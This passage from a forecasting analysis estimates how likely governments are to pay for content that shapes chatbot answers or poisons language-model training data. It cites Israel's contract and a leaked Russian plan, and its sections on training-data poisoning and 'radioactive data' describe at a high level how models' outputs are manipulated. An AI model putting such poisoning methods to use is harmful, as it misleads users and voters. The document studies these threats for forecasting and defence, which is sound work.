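The weight on each rate depends on what has happened since Israel's contract became public. Russia counts as the second state because of the leaked plan from its Social Design Agency (SDA), so a forecaster who starts from "two states in 15 months" and then updates on the leak counts it twice. Starting without the leak avoids this. Without it, no new state appeared in those 15 months, which is 7.4 times as likely at a rate of 1.0 a year as at 2.6. If the two rates start with equal odds, the slower one gets 88% of the weight, and the base rate is 0.88 × 41% + 0.12 × 75%, or 45%.

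Counting the leak adds one new state to those 15 months. The weight on the slower rate falls to 75% and the probability rises to 50%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The ratio is small because the plan concerns Russia, which question 1 excludes, so the leak is evidence only that the idea has spread beyond Israel's contractors.

The null audit is the study of Latvia's election by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who found no rise in hostile-state sources before the vote. Suppose a null result like this would appear 90% of the time if another state is about to be caught paying, and 95% of the time if none is. The likelihood ratio is then 90/95, or about 0.95. Officials buy these services without good evidence that they work, so an audit of the services' effects is weak evidence about who will buy them next.

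Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review, reports that the US government de-emphasised FARA enforcement in 2025. The attorney general's memos disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Some agents may no longer bother to register, although Clock Tower X and Piro both registered after the change. A ratio of 0.9 seems fair.

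Jacob Shapiro, a co-author of the Princeton dataset on influence campaigns, said in an October 2025 talk that only China and Russia still launch new operations, according to CREST's *Disinformation* (2025). Most other states now concentrate on their own citizens. This also lowers the odds, but only slightly, because Shapiro was describing campaigns that pose as domestic, which excludes disclosed contracts like Israel's.

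The largest adjustment goes the other way, because optimising text for chatbots has become an ordinary commercial service. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes American campaigns trying to get chatbots to recommend them on particular issues, and Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* notes that Israel is far from the only user of the technique. A Washington firm can now add chatbot work to a foreign government's contract as routinely as it once added search engine optimisation.

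| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate without the leak | | 0.82 | 45% |
| Leaked SDA plan | 1.2 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Null audit | 0.95 | 0.93 | 48% |
| Weaker FARA enforcement | 0.9 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Fewer new foreign campaigns | 0.9 | 0.76 | 43% |
| Chatbot work now an ordinary service | 1.8 | 1.36 | 58% |

The ratio of 1.8 is the least certain number in the table. Leaving it out would give 43%, and a ratio of 3 would give 69%. Over the four years to the end of 2030, the two halved rates give 90% without the smaller adjustments, which are too unreliable that far ahead to be worth applying.

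The forecast should also fall as time passes without a case. A 58% chance over 1.07 years implies about 33% over the final six months, so a forecaster who has seen no case by 1 July 2027 should be at 33% or a little lower.

### Counting one leak eight times

Many publications have covered the leaked SDA files. VSquare, an investigative outlet, reported on them with Delfi Estonia and the OCCRP consortium, and United24 Media summarised the consortium's findings. Khodorkovsky's blog translated the plan. Baker and Bengani wrote about the files for Bloomberg, and a trade journal and an opinion site reprinted their article. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) is an incident-database entry on the same project, and Siskind wrote a commentary based on the leak.

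The eight pages all appear to be about one body of documents. Counting the leak once raises the forecast for question 1 from 45% to 50%, and counting it twice raises it to 54%. A forecaster who applied the ratio of 1.2 to each page would multiply the odds by 4.3 and arrive at 78%, without learning anything new about any other government.

Later reports sometimes add real evidence. Baker and Bengani confirmed that the websites in the screenshots had existed, and also traced almost all of them to one Russian internet address. This supports the authenticity of the files, but the ratio of 1.2 is already based on the files being genuine. The finding would justify a separate update only if the forecaster had initially doubted that.

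### The other four questions

**Naming training data (question 2).** Three sets of documents so far show or propose efforts to influence model answers (Clock Tower X's contract, Piro's filings and the SDA plan), but none clearly names training data. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such short records, estimates the chance that the next set will do so as (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. If three more sets emerge by the end of 2027, the rule gives a 43% chance that at least one will name training data.

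That is too high, because the rule starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, and contractors have good commercial reasons to prefer retrieval. Cutting the odds by 70% gives 18%. An official statement or national data plan, most plausibly from China or Taiwan, is a separate route with perhaps a 12% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.82 × 0.88, or 28%. The same pace would give 71% by the end of 2030, but 60% is more sensible, since a quiet 2027 would suggest that the pace was an overestimate.

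**The number of states (question 3).** Starting from two states and weighting the slower rate at 75%, the calculation gives these chances:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 states | 73% | 90% | 99% |
| At least 5 | 20% | 48% | 83% |
| At least 10 | Under 1% | 5% | 25% |

The historical rates are based largely on press reports, whereas question 3 requires a contract, a budget line or an authenticated plan. The commercial spread of chatbot work offsets part of that difference. Cutting the odds by a quarter to account for the rest gives the forecasts at the start of the section, except that 99% is lowered to 95% to allow for both historical rates being wrong. Before the cut, the chance of ten states by 2030 is about 83% at the faster rate and 6% at the slower one, so it depends almost entirely on which rate is right.

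**Spending (question 4).** Governments have the money. Gizmodo reports Politico's estimate that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing American opinion, with some of it going to content for chatbots. But public records may not label such spending separately, and none yet assigns even $1 million specifically to chatbot work. If there is a 30% chance that some state spends more than $10 million on political content in 2027, and a 12% chance that its records would show it if it did, the combined probability is about 4%. For any year up to 2030, reasonable guesses are 60% and 30%, which give 18%.

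**A traced change (question 5).** A positive answer requires four things to happen:

| Step | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A programme changes some group of answers by 10 points through training | 25% | 45% |
| Researchers run the right comparison on those answers | 40% | 65% |
| They can link the programme's text to the model | 40% | 50% |
| They publish in time | 50% | 70% |
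| All four | 2% | 10% |

Multiplying guesses like this tends to produce numbers that are too low, because the steps make one another more likely. For example, a leak that exposed a programme would also show researchers which answers to test. Raising the results to 3% and 12% allows for this. Such a finding is most likely in a small language. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that safety teams may have too few speakers of smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of training data.

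### Evidence that should change the numbers

The multipliers below are rough and apply to the odds. Each is meant for evidence that is new and comes from a source the forecaster hasn't already counted.

| Possible evidence | Question and date | Multiply the odds by | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tender asks for text to train other people's models, but states no political purpose | 2, end of 2027 | 4 | 28% to 61% |
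| A Washington firm files a Gulf monarchy's contract for political content aimed at chatbots | 1 | | Settles it, and adds one state to question 3 |
| The US government stops requiring most foreign agents to register | 1, end of 2027 | 0.5 | 58% to 41% |
| A developer traces a changed answer to a state network, without measuring the size of the change | 5, end of 2028 | 15 | 3% to 32% |
| Several years of careful tests with search off find no effect | 5, end of 2030 | 0.3 | 12% to 4% |
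| The same null results | 1, end of 2030 | 0.9 | 90% to 89% |
| Large developers replace most open web text with licensed and synthetic text | 5, end of 2030 | 0.5 | 12% to 6% |
| A law makes developers list every domain they train on | 5, end of 2030 | 1.5 | 12% to 17% |

A tender naming both training data and a political purpose would nearly settle question 2, because a signed contract would usually follow. The null results that would cut the probability for question 5 by two-thirds should barely change the one for question 1, because contractors can keep selling the service despite them.

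If developers relied less on open web text, bulk publishing would be less useful, but governments might start offering datasets directly to developers. Those offers would leave a clearer statement of purpose, which would slightly raise the probability for question 2. A disclosure law would help researchers match a programme's sites to a model, and a domain's absence from the disclosure would be some evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

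### Published forecasts and their record

No public forecasting platform appears to have asked whether governments will target training data. The closest resolved question is about text generation. In *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Meta would report that a large language model may have been used in an influence operation. The crowd's final forecast was 16%, and the answer was no.

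One participant had given 90%, for the reason stated in the title of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *We are already seeing LLMs being used for influence operations*. The question was about what Meta's reports would show, but the participant seems to have forecast whether LLMs were being used this way, which may well have been true in 2023. It is easy to make the same mistake on all five questions here.

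Forecasters on another platform gave a higher probability for the following year. In Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), 64 forecasters put a 66% chance on Meta making such a claim about the 2024 US presidential election. The two questions cover different periods and are worded differently, so the gap between 16% and 66% doesn't necessarily mean that one crowd was wrong.

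Two other related forecasts don't help much in estimating how many governments will pay for chatbot content, because they measure something else. Mantic's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* concerns theft of a model from its developer before 2030. Its useful part is a detailed attribution rule, which excludes groups that merely use Russian tools. *From Russia with Influence* forecasts a rising risk of foreign interference in American elections up to 2036. It converts the wording of narrative assessments into probabilities, so part of any trend may reflect how analysts write about interference.

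*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known earlier predictions. Researchers at Georgetown, Stanford and OpenAI wrote the report, which grew out of a workshop of 30 experts in 2021. At the time, according to CyberScoop, nobody had deployed large language models in an influence campaign. The report describes its projections as "not intended as explicit forecasts" and gives no probabilities or dates for them, so we can judge them only loosely.

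Its prediction that automation would increase the scale of campaigns has held up well. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production. The prediction that hired firms would matter more also looks right, although that trend began years earlier. Contractors carried out or planned both the Israeli and the Russian chatbot work. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes documents indicating that the Chinese firm GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of Congress, but Axios could not verify the documents and GoLaxy denies the claims.

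Goldstein and colleagues also expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, and a more diverse group of them. They reasoned that AI saves money when a person can review more than 1/p posts in the time it takes to write one, where p is the share of the model's posts that are usable. If one post in five is usable, for example, the person has to review more than five in that time. Current models surely meet that condition easily, but the slow growth in Meta's country count suggests that relatively few new operators have appeared.

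The evidence on whether AI improves the quality of propaganda is mixed. Goldstein and colleagues thought AI might make messages more persuasive. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that many researchers expected the same, but that the campaigns in their own study relied on what they call "AI slop". Two Six Technologies, a US contractor that studied accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found Russia and China using accounts that behave more like people instead of flooding the platform. Better imitation doesn't guarantee an audience, since OpenAI said the elaborate Russian campaign it exposed in August 2026 had reached relatively few people. Nobody can properly test the prediction that AI would make propaganda harder to discover, because undiscovered campaigns are missing from the record.

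The report came closest to this subject in two brief passages. In one sentence, Goldstein and colleagues suggested that operators might manipulate "innocuous chatbots" to spread propaganda, citing early research on poisoned models. Elsewhere, they discussed a possible defence in which governments or companies would secretly post "radioactive data", text designed to leave a detectable trace in any model trained on it. They expected developers to collect this text, but warned that filters might remove it, that it would affect only models trained in the same language, and that nobody knew how much would be needed. A propagandist faces the same obstacles. The group had thought of the method but gave it far less attention than automated writing, which is a reason to keep some probability for tactics that no current list includes.

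Siskind predicted in September 2026 that the United States would be targeted next, in that November's elections. On 20 October a fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. The prediction was broadly right about the target, although an American election was an easy target to predict.

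### Common errors

The Talarico case is a good test of whether a forecaster can tell retrieval from training. The Council on Foreign Relations published its account 13 days after the video appeared, far too soon for pretraining to have played any part, so the case should not change the forecast for question 5. GDI's audit of data voids should not change it either, because the audit also examined models with search. projectosint, a newsletter on open-source investigation, makes the distinction correctly for the Hanover Institute. It accepts that chatbots cited the site's pages, but treats any change to the models or their training data as not established.

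The error often arises when someone summarises a summary. Baker and Bengani describe the SDA's project as an effort to capture search traffic and influence chatbots. The OECD entry's machine-generated summary calls the same project a campaign to "poison AI training data". A forecaster who read only that entry might think question 2 was nearly settled.

Another error is to treat the date a programme was exposed as the date it began. Israel's first contract dates from 8 September 2025, the German part of the SDA plan from no later than 15 January 2026, and Piro's agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post, from 30 April. These dates are about four months and three and a half months apart, a nearly steady pace. But the public learned of the three in September, late May and August, at intervals of eight months and less than three. A forecaster who used the dates of exposure would see a sharp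 acceleration that the documents don't support.

Headlines also cluster around a single source, as they did with the SDA leak. In a 2025 commentary for UTS, Radina lists warnings from Australian broadcasters, EUvsDisinfo and others about Russia infecting or poisoning chatbots, and asks whether the coverage amounts to a moral panic. Before updating on a new story, a forecaster should find the document or dataset behind it and check whether the log already includes that source. Null results need the same check, because two articles may report the same audit.

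### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the usual measure of forecast accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. On the RAND question, the crowd's 16% scored 0.026 and the participant's 90% scored 0.81. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

A comparison with the plain base rate shows whether the adjustments helped:

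| Forecast on question 1 | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, the base rate without the leak | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 58%, after all the adjustments | 0.18 | 0.34 |

One outcome would be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because both numbers are close to 50%. The questions also overlap. A "yes" on question 1 guarantees at least three states in question 3, so counting both as successes would reward the same insight twice. A fairer score averages the thresholds within question 3 first, then weights the five questions equally.

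The Brier score works poorly for rare events. If question 5 resolved "yes" by the end of 2028, a forecast of 3% would score 0.94 and a forecast of 1% would score 0.98, even though the second probability is a third of the first. A logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates them more clearly, at 3.5 and 4.6.

Forecasters should save every revision with its date and average their scores over the whole period. Otherwise someone who moved to 99% the day after a contract appeared would score as well as someone who had expected it for a year. They should also record when each programme began. If a document published in 2029 shows that a third state was already paying in 2027, question 1 still resolves "no" for its 2027 deadline, but the forecaster will know that the error was in estimating how quickly such work becomes public.
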